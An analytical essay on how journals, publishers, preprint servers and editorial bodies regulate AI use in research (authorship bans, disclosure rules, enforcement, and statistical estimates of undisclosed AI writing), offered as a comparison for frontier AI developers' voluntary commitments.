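# Scientific self-regulation of AI use as a model for frontier AI developers

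## Who makes the rules in science, and what power do they have?

Self-regulation means that a group, rather than the state, sets rules for its members, monitors them and punishes violations. Scientific publishing has long worked mostly this way. Researchers, editors and publishers decide who counts as an author, what a paper must disclose and how to respond to dishonesty. The law plays a mostly peripheral role. In the United States, for example, it governs how universities investigate misconduct. Since 2023, researchers, editors and publishers have also been writing rules on the use of AI in research.

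Any system of self-regulation needs someone to set norms, find breaches and punish them. One body can do all three, but in science the work is usually divided among several. For some norms, nobody looks for breaches.

A similar arrangement now covers much of the safety policy of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Many of their safety promises, including a recent White House commitment of September 2026, are voluntary commitments, which are public promises that carry no legal penalty of their own if a company breaks them. People compare the two settings because in both, specialists write rules for technical work that outsiders find hard to judge, and must then follow those rules themselves. Science also has a longer record to learn from, including many failures. One obvious weakness of the comparison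 is that authors need an editor's consent to publish in a journal, while AI companies still largely decide for themselves when to release a model.

### How a paper reaches print

By convention, an author submits a manuscript to one journal at a time. An editor looks at it first and may reject it without judging its scientific merit, because the topic does not suit the journal or the author has broken a submission rule. This is called a desk rejection. Manuscripts that the editor does not reject go to peer review, in which experts, usually from outside the editorial staff, assess the work and recommend a decision.

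Peer reviewers only advise journal editors. In medicine, *C. Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process* lets editors decide whether to send a paper out for review and whether to follow the reviewers' recommendations, positive or negative. Editors can also reject an article after accepting it if doubts arise about the integrity of the work. These rules are part of the Recommendations of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), a small group of editors whose guidance many medical journals say they follow.

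This power is strong, but it is limited to one journal. ICMJE asks editors to reject unwanted papers quickly so that authors can submit them elsewhere. It also tells editors to keep manuscripts confidential, including the fact that they received them, unless someone alleges dishonesty or fraud. An author who breaks a rule at one journal can therefore often submit the same paper to another, whose editor doesn't know about the violation.

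Editors keep their authority over an article after it is published. If the article has a significant error but is still basically sound, the journal issues a correction notice. Cambridge University Press' *Corrections, retractions and removals* calls the notice a corrigendum if the author made the mistake and an erratum if the journal or publisher did. Under BMJ's *Correction and retraction policies*, authors have no right to a correction. The journal decides whether to issue one, and its staff may turn down trivial requests.

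Retraction is the heavier measure. Cambridge University Press defines it as "the rescinding of an editorial decision to publish". According to ICMJE's *B. Scientific Misconduct*, the retracted article should stay in public view, with a clear label and a link to a notice that explains the reason. While an inquiry is open, the editor can publish an expression of concern, which warns readers that the article may be unreliable. Retractions rose from about 1,600 in 2013 to 10,000 in 2023, though most of those in 2023 were from journals of one publisher, Hindawi.

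It is less settled how fast an editor must act. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a membership charity that advises journals and publishers, revised its retraction guidelines in 2025. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reported that COPE now advises editors not to delay a retraction because the authors or their university are slow to cooperate. COPE set no deadline, and its chair, Nancy Chescheir, said cases vary too widely for one. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, whose checks on published work have led to many retractions, called the advice on timing "too vague" and said a notice can take many months to appear even after the decision to retract.

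Journal editors can act against a paper but have little power over its author. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *New Guidance from COPE* (2026), Natalie Ridgway, COPE's executive officer, said that editors, and sometimes publishers, judge whether a paper is credible, while the author's institution judges intent and guilt. A university can dismiss a fraudulent researcher and a funder can cut off funding, but an editor can do neither. Editors can, however, look into the researcher's other papers. ICMJE holds that nobody should take the earlier work of a proven fraud on trust, so editors may ask the author's institution to vouch for other papers in their journals, or may retract those as well.

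### Bodies that can refuse work

A gatekeeper is a body that controls access to something its users need. In research, that is usually publication, because hiring and grants depend on it.

Commercial publishers own many journals and earn money from subscriptions and from fees that authors pay per article. They set policies for all their journals at once and can act on the same scale. Retraction Watch describes mass retractions of hundreds or even thousands of papers after organised fraud. But a publisher that charges per article has a financial incentive to accept papers, because it earns nothing from a rejection. The extreme cases are what ICMJE calls predatory or pseudo-journals, which accept nearly everything, charge the author, and often only pretend to carry out peer review.

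Learned societies are membership organisations of researchers in one field, funded by dues and, in many cases, journal income. A society that publishes a journal has power over authors, whose papers it can reject, and over members, whom it can discipline under its own statutes. The bodies that handle discipline tend to be small and close to the leadership. The Midwest Political Science Association (MPSA), for example, has a five-member ethics committee. Under the rules in MPSA's *Committee on Professional Ethics (COPE)*, the association's Executive Committee appoints new committee members after the first year. (This committee is separate from the Committee on Publication Ethics, also known as COPE.) Losing membership is also a milder penalty than it may seem, since most society journals accept papers from non-members.

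Societies also write norms for others, but these carry much less force. The Royal Society of Chemistry's *Joint commitment's editor code of conduct policy* (2026) provides a template code for editors at publishers that have signed a joint pledge on inclusion and diversity. Each publisher may adapt the template to suit its own journals.

Conferences matter most in computer science, where a paper at a leading conference counts for at least as much as a journal article does in other fields. Registration fees and sponsors cover the costs. The programme chairs, researchers who serve for about a year, act as editors. They can desk-reject a paper, send it to reviewers, and accept or refuse it on a fixed timetable. Losing a place is a harsher penalty because of that timetable, since the author may wait months for a comparable chance. The largest machine-learning conferences also recruit reviewers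 from among the authors, so the chairs have some power over reviewers too.

Researchers post papers on the preprint server arXiv before peer review, and much new work in physics, mathematics and computer science first appears there. Paul Ginsparg started it at Los Alamos in 1991, when it received about ten papers a month. It now receives an average of 24,000 a month. In July 2026 it left Cornell University to become an independent nonprofit. Simons Foundation International, member institutions and donors pay for it, and it is free for authors and readers. Volunteer moderators check that a submission fits its subject category and has scholarly value. This is a much lighter test than peer review, but arXiv may decline a paper at its sole discretion, even one that a journal has already published.

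arXiv is also the clearest case of one body making rules, checking for breaches and punishing them. It holds authors responsible for anything an AI tool writes in their papers. To find breaches, it uses a detection algorithm and takes complaints from readers. An author who submits unchecked output from a language model risks a year's suspension, as CERN Courier (2026) reported.

### Bodies that advise

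Editorial consortia are standing groups of editors or publishers that issue shared standards. They don't handle manuscripts, so they can't reject papers themselves, and any power they have depends on their members.

COPE is the broadest of them. Journals, publishers, universities, companies and individuals can all join, and their subscriptions provide most of its income. A committee vets each application, and a rejected applicant must wait a year before trying again. Under the regulations in COPE (2021), every member has one vote whatever its size. But a publisher's member journals also vote, each through a different person, so a publisher with a hundred member journals has ties to 101 votes.

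In return, members get advice, a say in elections and the right to display the COPE logo, which shows authors that a journal has signed up to certain standards. COPE can take that right away by revoking membership, the last step in the sanctions process laid out in COPE (2019). Its reach is otherwise narrow. It hears complaints about member journals and publishers but not about member universities, and it reviews the steps a journal took without ruling on the editorial decision itself. COPE describes its role as educational and does not investigate cases. In an August 2026 interview with The Scholarly Kitchen, Ridgway said that COPE "is not a regulator" and described its new code as a set of mandated standards for members.

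ICMJE, by contrast, keeps its membership very small. It lists fourteen journals, the US National Library of Medicine and the World Association of Medical Editors, whose representatives meet once a year and fund their own work on the Recommendations. Outsiders may send comments, but membership is not open to every journal that wants to join. The committee itself has very little power over anyone. Its influence comes from its member editors, who run the *New England Journal of Medicine*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, *The BMJ* and other journals in which medical researchers badly want to publish. An author who dislikes one journal's rule can usually submit to another of the same standing, but that option largely disappears when all these journals adopt the rule.

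Individuals can join the World Association of Medical Editors (WAME) if they edit peer-reviewed medical journals or are scholars who study editing. Membership was free when Gastel (2014), in *Resource of the Week #170*, counted about 2,000 members from more than 1,000 journals, but the *Bylaws of the World Association of Medical Editors* allow the board to levy dues if it sees the need. The board can also remove a member for disruptive conduct by a two-thirds vote after one written warning. The threat of removal is a weak deterrent because the board keeps removals secret unless all board members agree to disclose them, and a removed editor can still edit their journal.

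STM is a trade association of commercial and non-profit publishers, which pay it dues. It can set terms for its members, and its *Code of Conduct* is addressed to them. Authors rarely deal with STM.

### A norm without a check

Enforcing a rule usually involves several of these bodies. COPE's 2025 guidelines, for instance, list undisclosed use of AI among the kinds of misrepresentation for which an editor should retract a paper, but COPE does not look for such papers itself. An editor may notice one, or a reader may write in. The journal then decides what to do about the article, while the university deals with the author. If nobody notices the violation, the rule is not enforced.

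For years, ICMJE kept a public list of journals that had written in to say they followed its Recommendations. The committee thought the list would help spread good standards, but being listed did not certify that a journal complied or make it a member. ICMJE then learned that many of the listed journals did not follow the Recommendations at all. In April 2025, it decided to stop keeping the list because it could not verify it and predatory publishing was growing (ICMJE, 2025).

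Any journal could claim to follow the Recommendations, and it faced no penalty if the claim was false. Pseudo-journals therefore had good reason to make false claims, and ICMJE warns authors that they do, sometimes while also falsely claiming ICMJE membership. Editors across medicine took the committee's norm seriously, but the committee had no way to find out who broke it. Its answers to common questions still state that "a large number of journals follow the ICMJE Recommendations", but it no longer offers a list of them.

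## What rules on AI did journals, publishers and societies adopt?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By mid-February 2023, several of the largest publishers and editorial consortia had decided that an AI tool cannot be an author of a research paper. Most also adopted a disclosure rule, which permits AI use but requires authors to say which tool they used and for what. Editors have since revised the details several times, with many changes in the second half of 2026, but the ban on AI authors remains.

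### The first weeks of 2023

The first policies responded to a handful of papers. In January 2023, Stokel-Walker's *ChatGPT listed as author on research papers* identified four articles and preprints that credited a chatbot. The oldest was a June 2022 preprint written with GPT-3, a predecessor of ChatGPT. One of its human authors, Almira Osmanovic Thunström, said that one journal had rejected it after review and another had accepted it with GPT-3 still listed as an author. A December 2022 preprint on medical education listed ChatGPT among its twelve authors. Alex Zhavoronkov, who runs the drug-discovery company Insilico Medicine, named ChatGPT as co-author of an article in *Oncoscience*. The fourth was an editorial in *Nurse Education in Practice*, whose editor-in-chief said the journal had missed the credit because editorials go through a different system from research papers. He promised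 a correction.

Richard Sever, a co-founder of medRxiv, the preprint server that hosted the medical-education paper, pointed out that people had listed pets and fictional characters as authors before. He called the problem "a checking issue rather than a policy issue", but publishers still wrote policies to address it.

Springer Nature, which publishes nearly 3,000 journals, changed its guidelines on 24 January 2023, according to a news report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Journals Ban Listing of ChatGPT as Co-Author on Papers*. An editorial in its best-known journal, *Nature*, set out two rules. No large language model (a program that generates text from statistical patterns in its training data) can be credited as an author, because authorship carries accountability, which a tool cannot take on. Researchers who use such a model should say so in the methods or acknowledgements, or in the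 introduction if the paper has neither. NISO, a standards body for publishers and libraries, reprinted both rules that month in *Springer-Nature Sets Policy on Using ChatGPT* (2023).

Two days after Springer Nature announced its rules, the *Science* journals adopted much stricter ones. Their editor-in-chief, Holden Thorp, announced in *Science* (2023) that authors could not use text, figures, images or graphics made with ChatGPT or any other AI tool. A violation would count as scientific misconduct, on a par with altered images or plagiarism. He exempted data sets that researchers deliberately generate with AI.

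Thorp argued that the ban only made an existing rule explicit. Authors had for years signed a licence certifying that their work was "original", and he called text from ChatGPT "plagiarized from ChatGPT". This is a strained use of the word, because plagiarism normally means taking credit for another author's work, and the same editorial denied that ChatGPT could be an author. Thorp also cited a study in which academic reviewers caught only 63% of abstracts that ChatGPT had written, so he knew when he announced the ban that many violations would go unnoticed.

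*JAMA*'s editors published an editorial on nonhuman "authors" on 31 January. COPE (2023) first published its position statement on 13 February, saying it joined WAME, the JAMA Network and others in opposing AI authorship. COPE also told authors to disclose which tool they used and how, and held them fully responsible for everything in the manuscript, including the parts a tool produced. ICMJE updated its Recommendations in May. By October, publishers seemed to have reached a consensus on authorship, according to *Editors’ statement on the responsible use of generative AI technologies* (Kaebnick, Magnus and colleagues, 2023), written by a group of editors of bioethics and humanities journals. The editors cited ICMJE's May update as one source of the accountability argument.

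### Later revisions

The *Science* ban lasted less than ten months. On 16 November 2023, the journals began to accept AI-written text as long as authors acknowledged it, according to Times Higher Education's *Science journals overturn ban on ChatGPT-authored papers* (2023). Thorp and his executive editor, Valda Vinson, said they had taken a "very restrictive stance" while they waited to see which uses researchers would find acceptable. They said the new policy reflected changes at ICMJE, WAME and the Council of Science Editors. None of those bodies could have forced *Science* to change its policy, so this is decent evidence that a consortium's standards can influence even a very strong journal. The difficulty of enforcing a ban may also have mattered. A month earlier, Kaebnick and colleagues had called it too broad and perhaps impossible to enforce.

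In January 2024, ICMJE announced additional guidance on how authors should acknowledge help from AI and on the use of AI in the review process (ICMJE, 2024). In January 2026, it announced a new Section V with expanded guidance on AI in publishing (ICMJE, 2026). In this short section, ICMJE gives principles for authors, reviewers, editors and publishers, and tells journals to have their own AI policies that follow those principles.

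### What the policies have in common

Nearly all the policies prohibit naming AI as an author. Purdy found no exceptions among those analysed in *Journal and Publisher AI Policy Statements*. Cambridge University Press extends the ban to books in *Cambridge launches AI research ethics policy*. ICMJE also says that authors should not cite an AI tool as an author and may not reference AI-generated material as a primary source.

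It follows from the ban that the people who use an AI tool are responsible for its output, since the tool cannot be held responsible. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the opening of Section V, makes humans responsible for checking the accuracy of AI-generated content, citing the right sources, getting permission for copyrighted material and making sure that nothing is plagiarised. This rule is probably the easiest to apply, because an editor who finds an invented reference can hold the author accountable without establishing whether a chatbot invented it.

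Disclosure is harder to enforce because it depends on the author's honesty. Under ICMJE's rule, authors, reviewers and editors who use AI should say which tool they used and for what purpose. Kaebnick and colleagues gave several reasons for disclosure. Language models make factual errors and invent citations, so readers need to be careful. They can introduce bias into an author's ideas, much as a survey platform can into data. A user can also train one to imitate a living scholar's work, which may amount to plagiarism even if no single passage matches. But editors had no reliable way to detect undisclosed use. *Nature*'s January 2023 editorial said only that they could "perhaps" detect AI-generated text.

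The stated penalties for nondisclosure are also fairly mild. According to ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors*, nondisclosure may require corrective action and may count as misconduct "in some circumstances". *Science*'s original ban treated every violation as misconduct. After the journal reversed the ban, its guidelines said only that editors may decline to proceed with a manuscript if the authors used AI inappropriately.

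The last common rule applies the existing duty of confidentiality to AI. Under ICMJE's version, editors, reviewers and publishers should get the authors' explicit agreement before uploading a submitted manuscript to an AI system that cannot assure confidentiality.

### Where they differ

Most bodies want the same basic facts about AI use, but they want them in different places and in different amounts of detail.

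| Policy | Where authors disclose AI use | What they disclose |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature*, January 2023 | Methods or acknowledgements, otherwise the introduction or another suitable section | That they used a language model |
| COPE, February 2023 | Methods or a similar section | Which tool, and how they used it |
| *Science*, as reported by Times Higher Education, November 2023 | Cover letter, acknowledgements and methods | The tool, its version and the full prompt |
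| ICMJE, Section V, January 2026 | Cover letter and the appropriate section of the paper | Which tool, for what purpose, and how they used it |

The Scholarly Kitchen's *Academic Publishers Are Missing the Point on ChatGPT* (2023) quotes another early policy, which required authors to describe the content that AI created or edited and give the tool's name, version and extension numbers, and manufacturer. Because journals' requirements differ, an author who moves a rejected paper to another journal may have to rewrite the statement. *Science*'s demand for the full prompt made sense when a user typed one question and pasted in the answer, but it is much less practical for someone who has worked with a model over hundreds of exchanges.

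Policies also differ on small edits. ICMJE's text has no exemption for copy-editing, so on a literal reading an author who asks a chatbot to fix the grammar should disclose it. Oxford University Press asks authors to disclose only "significant" use. Kaebnick and colleagues saw little difference between some uses of AI and an ordinary grammar checker, but still advised authors to disclose when in doubt. Acta Orthopaedica's *AI policy* asks for disclosure of even light use and restricts AI in writing to improving language and readability, so authors may not leave the literature review, the medical insights or the conclusions to a model.

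The rules differ more sharply on images. COPE lets authors use AI to produce images as long as they disclose it, and ICMJE lists image creators among the tools authors should declare. *Science* kept its ban on AI-generated images and multimedia when it dropped the one on text. Authors need explicit permission from the editors to use them, which is granted case by case, for instance for papers about AI itself. The *Science* journals said this position might change as copyright law develops.

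The rules differ most on peer review. *Science* bars reviewers from using AI because doing so could breach confidentiality. ICMJE's looser wording seems to allow AI if the reviewer discloses it and uses a system that keeps the manuscript private, such as a model running on the reviewer's own computer. Kaebnick and colleagues accepted AI as an aid, for example to check whether an argument had already been published, but wanted humans to make the final judgment. Machine-learning conferences such as ICML have written their own reviewing policies.

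In October 2026 the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* adopted one of the strictest rules, forbidding referees and editors to share any part of a manuscript with AI or to use AI in formulating a report. The ban explicitly covers Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text (BJPS 2026). This protects authors' confidentiality, but it also deprives editors of a way to find authors who break the journal's AI rules. By contrast, Kaebnick and colleagues had recommended that editors have access to detection tools, even though such tools make mistakes.

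### Judging the risk of each use

By 2026, so many authors used AI that a rule separating papers made with it from papers made without it was of little use to editors. On 10 September, Springer Nature said in *Springer Nature launches updated AI policies and guidance* that its policies would shift their focus from whether someone had used AI to how they used it, what effect it could have, how much risk it introduced and whether a human kept proper oversight.

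In Springer Nature's examples, using AI to improve language, clean data or structure comments carries relatively little risk. Using it to suggest methods, find patterns in data or help interpret results can influence the substance of the work, so it calls for more assessment, oversight and transparency. The publisher still forbids using AI to generate conclusions or handing a peer review over to it.

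This fits the way people work with AI better than a single yes-or-no question, but it is harder to enforce. Whether an author used a language model is a question of fact, even if an editor can't always find out the answer, while whether the model helped to interpret results or generated the conclusion is a matter of degree that the author judges first. Some of the examples are also disputable. Data cleaning counts as a lower-risk use, but deciding which measurements to discard can change a study's result.

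Oxford University Press changed its guidelines the same day. *Supporting researchers to disclose AI use with confidence* (Heaton, 2026) presented the new policy as a response to a survey in which 74% of researchers were unclear about what to disclose. Book and article authors must now be open about any significant use of AI, verify what it generates, and take care when they give it unpublished or copyrighted work. Both publishers were responding to the same confusion, but their tests differ because Oxford did not adopt anything like Springer Nature's levels of risk.

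The American Astronomical Society (AAS) chose to require more disclosure. Its Publications Committee, made up of volunteer astronomers and planetary scientists, surveyed members and then wrote separate guides for authors and reviewers. The new rules, scheduled for autumn 2026, require a statement on AI use with every submission, and the guide for authors includes example wording. A mandatory statement has an advantage over a rule that applies only to users of AI, because an author who wants to hide AI use has to make a false statement instead of just saying nothing. But the AAS rule covers only the preparation of the manuscript, including its text, code and figures, and not the use of AI in research more generally. COPE's disclosure rule explicitly covers the collection and analysis of data, so an astronomer whose AI tool spotted the main pattern in the data might have to disclose that under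 COPE's rule but not under the society's.

Chinese journals issued a wave of rules on AI in August, the newspaper *China Youth Daily* reported (张 (2026), in *当学术期刊集体给AI“立规矩*). On 19 August, the journals in a national programme for leading scientific periodicals issued a joint pledge on research integrity. Its third article calls for disclosure systems in which authors declare what they used AI for and to what extent. At least five journals had published their own rules in the preceding two weeks or so. One economics journal allows AI for literature searches, proofreading, polishing and formatting, while another, *Consumer Economics* (消费经济), forbids manuscripts that AI mainly generated or rewrote. The social science journal of Beijing Technology and Business University accepts only natural persons with legal capacity as authors. None of the journals banned AI altogether. Their rules are close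 to those Western publishers settled on in 2023, which suggests that quite different publishing systems can adopt the same basic rules.

Preprint servers and other journals were still working on their policies at the end of the year. openRxiv's *How we’re approaching AI at bioRxiv and medRxiv* (2026), published in October, described consultations with its boards, a working group and the wider research community. The two servers had seen more AI-assisted submissions, but not yet the flood others reported. On 2 December, PLOS Medicine (2026) published an editorial explaining to authors, reviewers and readers the recent updates to its publisher's AI policies.

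### The argument from accountability

Editors agree that an AI tool cannot be an author, because an author must be accountable for the work and an AI tool cannot be. They mean different things by accountability, though, and some versions of the argument are better than others.

COPE's argument against AI authorship is largely legal. An AI tool is not a legal entity, so it cannot declare a conflict of interest or manage copyright and licences. Steinn Sigurdsson, then scientific director of arXiv, similarly told Stokel-Walker in 2023 that software cannot consent to terms of use or grant the right to distribute a paper. These points are true, but they don't apply to the company that owns the model, which is a legal entity and can sign a licence.

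In May 2026, OpenAI released a paper on the Erdős unit distance problem, a famous geometry question, with "OpenAI" as its only author. Sebastien Bubeck of OpenAI said the result was an achievement of the whole company. In *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow accepted this and compared the paper with one on the Higgs boson whose author line reads only "ATLAS Collaboration", with nearly three thousand names at the end. Fortnow thought that if OpenAI wanted to publish the paper formally, it should list everyone who worked on the model and name a corresponding author to handle the legal duties. The Beijing journal's rule clearly excludes a company as author, but COPE's statement doesn't.

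Kaebnick and colleagues relied on moral responsibility instead. They conceded that a language model might be able to explain how an article came about, which is one part of being accountable, but argued that it lacks moral responsibility because only persons can have that. They admitted that this could look like winning the argument by definition. In defence, they said that their journals exist partly to sustain a community of people who think responsibly about ethics, and that producing publishable papers is not enough. BJPS similarly describes philosophy as a discipline "conducted by persons, for persons" that aims at understanding as well as truth.

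This defence is persuasive for bioethics and philosophy, but weaker for fields where a result is equally useful whoever found it. An engineer who needs a faster algorithm has little reason to care whether its inventor belongs to a moral community. The defence also ties the rule to a view about what AI systems are, and that view could change. *Nature*'s policy seems to allow for this, since its wording, preserved in UC Merced's *Nature Statement on Authorship and AI*, was that language models "do not currently satisfy our authorship criteria".

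A more practical argument is that someone must be accountable for a paper. When one turns out to be wrong or fraudulent, the journal needs someone to write to, and the university needs someone to investigate and perhaps dismiss. A language model cannot fill either role. I don't think editors need to decide what machines are to make this argument, because the threat of consequences works on people and has no clear equivalent for a chatbot.

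Yet the practical argument shows only that every paper needs at least one accountable human, and a paper by two professors and a language model would meet that requirement. To exclude the model, editors need a further norm that every co-author must be accountable. Matt Hodgkinson, a research-integrity manager who spoke to Stokel-Walker, said that existing guidelines already contained this norm. Under them, a co-author must make a significant scholarly contribution and be able to agree to authorship and take responsibility for at least their own part. He thought ChatGPT might meet the contribution requirement but not the responsibility requirement.

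An author list assigns credit as well as responsibility. Readers, hiring committees and prize juries use it to judge who had the ideas. If a model contributes most of them, a list that correctly shows who is responsible can still be misleading about who deserves the credit.

### A proof whose main ideas came from AI

This happened in November 2026 with *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (2026), which Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted on a preprint server for theoretical computer science. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total weight, such as length, that connects every point in a network. Their algorithm finds one in linear time, which means the number of steps grows in proportion to the size of the network. It makes no random choices. The best earlier method without random choices was slower than linear time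 by a factor that grows extremely slowly, and removing that factor had been a major open problem for decades.

*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas of the proof "were entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra) "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The researchers then carefully verified the proof, simplified it and made it clearer.

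The paper meets COPE's authorship rule because three people signed it, can answer for any error, and disclosed the tool and what it did. It fits Hodgkinson's two requirements less well. The model made a very significant scholarly contribution but cannot take responsibility, and the three people who can take responsibility say they contributed little to the main ideas. I would count checking and simplifying a proof of this importance as enough scholarly work for authorship, but it is not what readers normally assume when they see three names on the solution to a famous problem.

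 The authorship rule settles the matter by leaving the model off the list, and the disclosure statement has to supply the credit.

This means readers can credit work correctly only if researchers disclose their use of AI. If the three had not mentioned AI, their author list would have been the same, and readers would have credited them with solving the problem. Fortnow imagined a similar case in which a professor writes a paper with a student by email, then discovers that the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back its answers. He thought the student should be removed from the paper, but found it strange for the professor to publish it as sole author. He also thought that someone who uses a publicly released model to solve an open problem should disclose its role but need not add its developer as an author.

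Some stricter policies might not allow the paper itself. Acta Orthopaedica does not let a language model generate scientific insights, although as a surgical journal it would never receive a paper on algorithms. Springer Nature, which does publish computer science, forbids the use of AI to generate conclusions. An editor there could accept the paper because humans verified the proof, or reject it because the model produced the central result. Rejection would penalise Khanna and his colleagues for disclosing the model's role, while a team that hid it could publish the same theorem.

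These rules bind only those who need a journal. OpenAI put its name on the Erdős paper without asking an editor. A reader commenting on Fortnow's post noted that Anthropic had then announced a disproof with "Claude", its AI model, as an author. Journals can refuse to publish such papers, but a refusal does little harm to a company that releases its proofs on its own website.

### Why agreement came quickly

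Publishers agreed to ban AI authorship within a few weeks, largely because the ban lost them hardly any papers or fees. Stokel-Walker found only four papers that credited a chatbot. Taylor & Francis, another large publisher, had not received a single submission that named ChatGPT as co-author, and Sigurdsson knew of none on arXiv. Authors could also go on using the tools. When Cambridge University Press announced its ban on AI authors, Mandy Hill, its managing director for academic publishing, said authors should be free to use new technologies "as they see fit within appropriate guidelines".

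Editors also had to invent very little. They already expected authors to take responsibility for their work, sign licences and declare conflicts of interest, and only had to point out that a chatbot could do none of these. The structure of publishing helped too, because Springer Nature could change the rules for thousands of journals in a day, and COPE could endorse a position that WAME and *JAMA* had already worked out.

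*Science*'s ban on AI-written text was a different kind of rule because it prohibited a tool many authors wanted to use, it had no close precedent, and editors could not reliably detect violations. Other leading bodies chose disclosure instead, and *Science* did the same later that year.

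## Do authors disclose their use of AI?

Most authors who write with AI don't say so in their papers. Peking University researchers He and Bu (2025) tested this in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*. They examined 5,114 journals, all in the top quarter of their fields by citation impact, and 5.2 million papers that those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025.

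In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy on authors' use of AI in writing. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI but required disclosure, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without disclosure. He and Bu found no policy at the other 1,529 journals. By October 2025, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

AI-assisted writing grew at about the same pace in journals with and without a policy, and hardly anyone disclosed it. He and Bu collected the full texts of 164,579 papers, of which 75,172 dated from 2023 or later. They searched the methods and acknowledgements by keyword for disclosures of AI help with writing, then used a language model to discard false matches. They found 76 disclosures, equal to about 0.1% of the papers from 2023 or later.

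The disclosure rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first three months of 2025, but both figures are based on very few papers. The sample included only 4,513 papers from 2025, so at most about 19 of them disclosed AI use. The count also misses some authors who disclosed it, because a statement in a cover letter or submission form may never reach the published text.

### Estimating AI use across many papers

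He and Bu measured AI writing in the papers with a method that estimates its share of a large body of text without classifying individual papers. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) introduced the method for peer reviews at AI conferences, and Liang, Zhang and colleagues adapted it to research papers in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers* (2025).

The method works because language models overuse certain words. "Pivotal", "intricate", "realm" and "showcasing" were rare in computer science abstracts for more than a decade, then surged in 2023. Liang and colleagues turned such shifts into an estimate in four steps:

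1. They took papers from 2020, before ChatGPT, and calculated the fraction of sentences that contained each word.
2. They made AI text with the same content. A language model reduced a human paragraph to an outline, then wrote a new paragraph from the outline. They calculated the same word fractions for this text.
3. They treated newer papers as a mixture of the two. If α is the AI share, the probability of any sentence is (1 − α) times its probability under the human word frequencies, plus α times its probability under the AI ones.
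4. They searched for the value of α that made the whole set of observed sentences most probable. Statisticians call this a maximum likelihood estimate.

To illustrate with one word and invented numbers, suppose "pivotal" appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of AI sentences, and 3% of the sentences in a new set of papers. The AI share of the new sentences must then be 20%, because 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 11% = 3%.

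This method cannot prove that a particular paper contains AI-written text. In the same example, out of 1,000 such sentences, "pivotal" appears in 8 of the 800 written by people and 22 of the 200 written by a model. An editor who treated the word as proof would be wrong in 8 of 30 accusations and would miss 178 of the 200 AI sentences, even though the overall estimate of 20% is correct. Real estimates use hundreds or thousands of words, which gives much better evidence, but some people write like a chatbot without using one.

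Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text with a known AI share of 0% to 25%, and its estimates were within 3.5 percentage points of the true share. For computer science abstracts from November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, it estimated an AI share of 2.4%. Analysts can correct a total for a false-positive rate like that, but the correction doesn't help an editor judge whether a particular paper contains AI text.

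The estimates also depend on how researchers produce the AI text for comparison. According to *Most Biomedical Publications Show Signs of LLM-Assisted Writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026), two earlier studies of computer science abstracts from early 2024 reached different estimates, 35% and 18%, largely because they used different prompts and models.

He and Bu applied the method to the adjectives in abstracts and checked the results in three other ways. Two checks based on lists of telltale words agreed closely with the main estimates (correlations of 0.94 and 0.98). The third, an online detector that they ran on 30 abstracts a month, agreed less well (0.66). These checks support the upward trend more than the exact level, because any two measures that rise after 2022 will be correlated.

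### Share of text and share of papers

For the first quarter of 2025, He and Bu put the ratio of AI use to disclosure at about 40 to 1. With a disclosure rate of 0.43%, that implies an AI share of about 17% (40 × 0.43%). They then restated the ratio in terms of papers, writing that for every 40 papers with statistical evidence of AI use, only one disclosed it. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) repeated this version.

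The restatement treats a share of text as a share of papers. Liang and colleagues counted sentences, and He and Bu describe their figure as an estimate for a whole group of papers. If 17% is a share of text, AI could have written one paper in six from start to finish, or one sentence in six in every paper. The share of papers containing any AI text would then be at least 17%, and probably much higher, so 40 to 1 would understate the gap.

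Holzwarth and colleagues show how much the unit of measurement matters. They studied 1.2 million biomedical papers using a different method that needs no AI-written text for comparison. For 379 words that had become suspiciously common, they projected the pre-ChatGPT trend forward and measured how far actual use exceeded it. For example, the word "these" should have appeared in 33% of abstracts in December 2025 but appeared in 50%. At least a quarter of the abstracts that would otherwise have lacked the word therefore contained it, which puts AI use at 25% or more. Combining many words raises this minimum, and in simulations the highest minimum came within two percentage points of the true share.

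For December 2025, they estimated AI use in the same set of papers at 40% for a random 255-word passage, 68% for abstracts and 89% for whole papers. The main weakness is the projection, because people who read a lot of AI text may start to write like it, which would inflate the estimates. But Kyle Siler, who recently analysed 7.3 million articles from four publishers, also found high use. He estimated that 57% of the articles from 2025 showed AI influence, up from 12% in 2023.

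If the papers in He and Bu's sample resembled the biomedical ones, the ratio of use to disclosure in early 2025 would be more than 100 to 1. Undisclosed use doesn't always break a journal's rules, since some journals exempt light editing and a paper counts towards the 89% even if its authors only had a few paragraphs polished. The 17% probably better reflects the kind of use that journals want to know about. When Liang and colleagues had a model merely proofread human text, their estimate rose by only about one point, so the method mostly detects heavier rewriting. He and Bu, by contrast, say they cannot separate polishing from ghostwriting.

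### Did the policies have any effect?

He and Bu conclude that policies failed to curb AI-assisted writing, but their data provide little evidence about cause and effect. The average monthly growth of the AI share, measured in logarithms, was 0.042 in journals with a policy and 0.059 in journals without one. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.722). However, the test used only a few dozen monthly values per group, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

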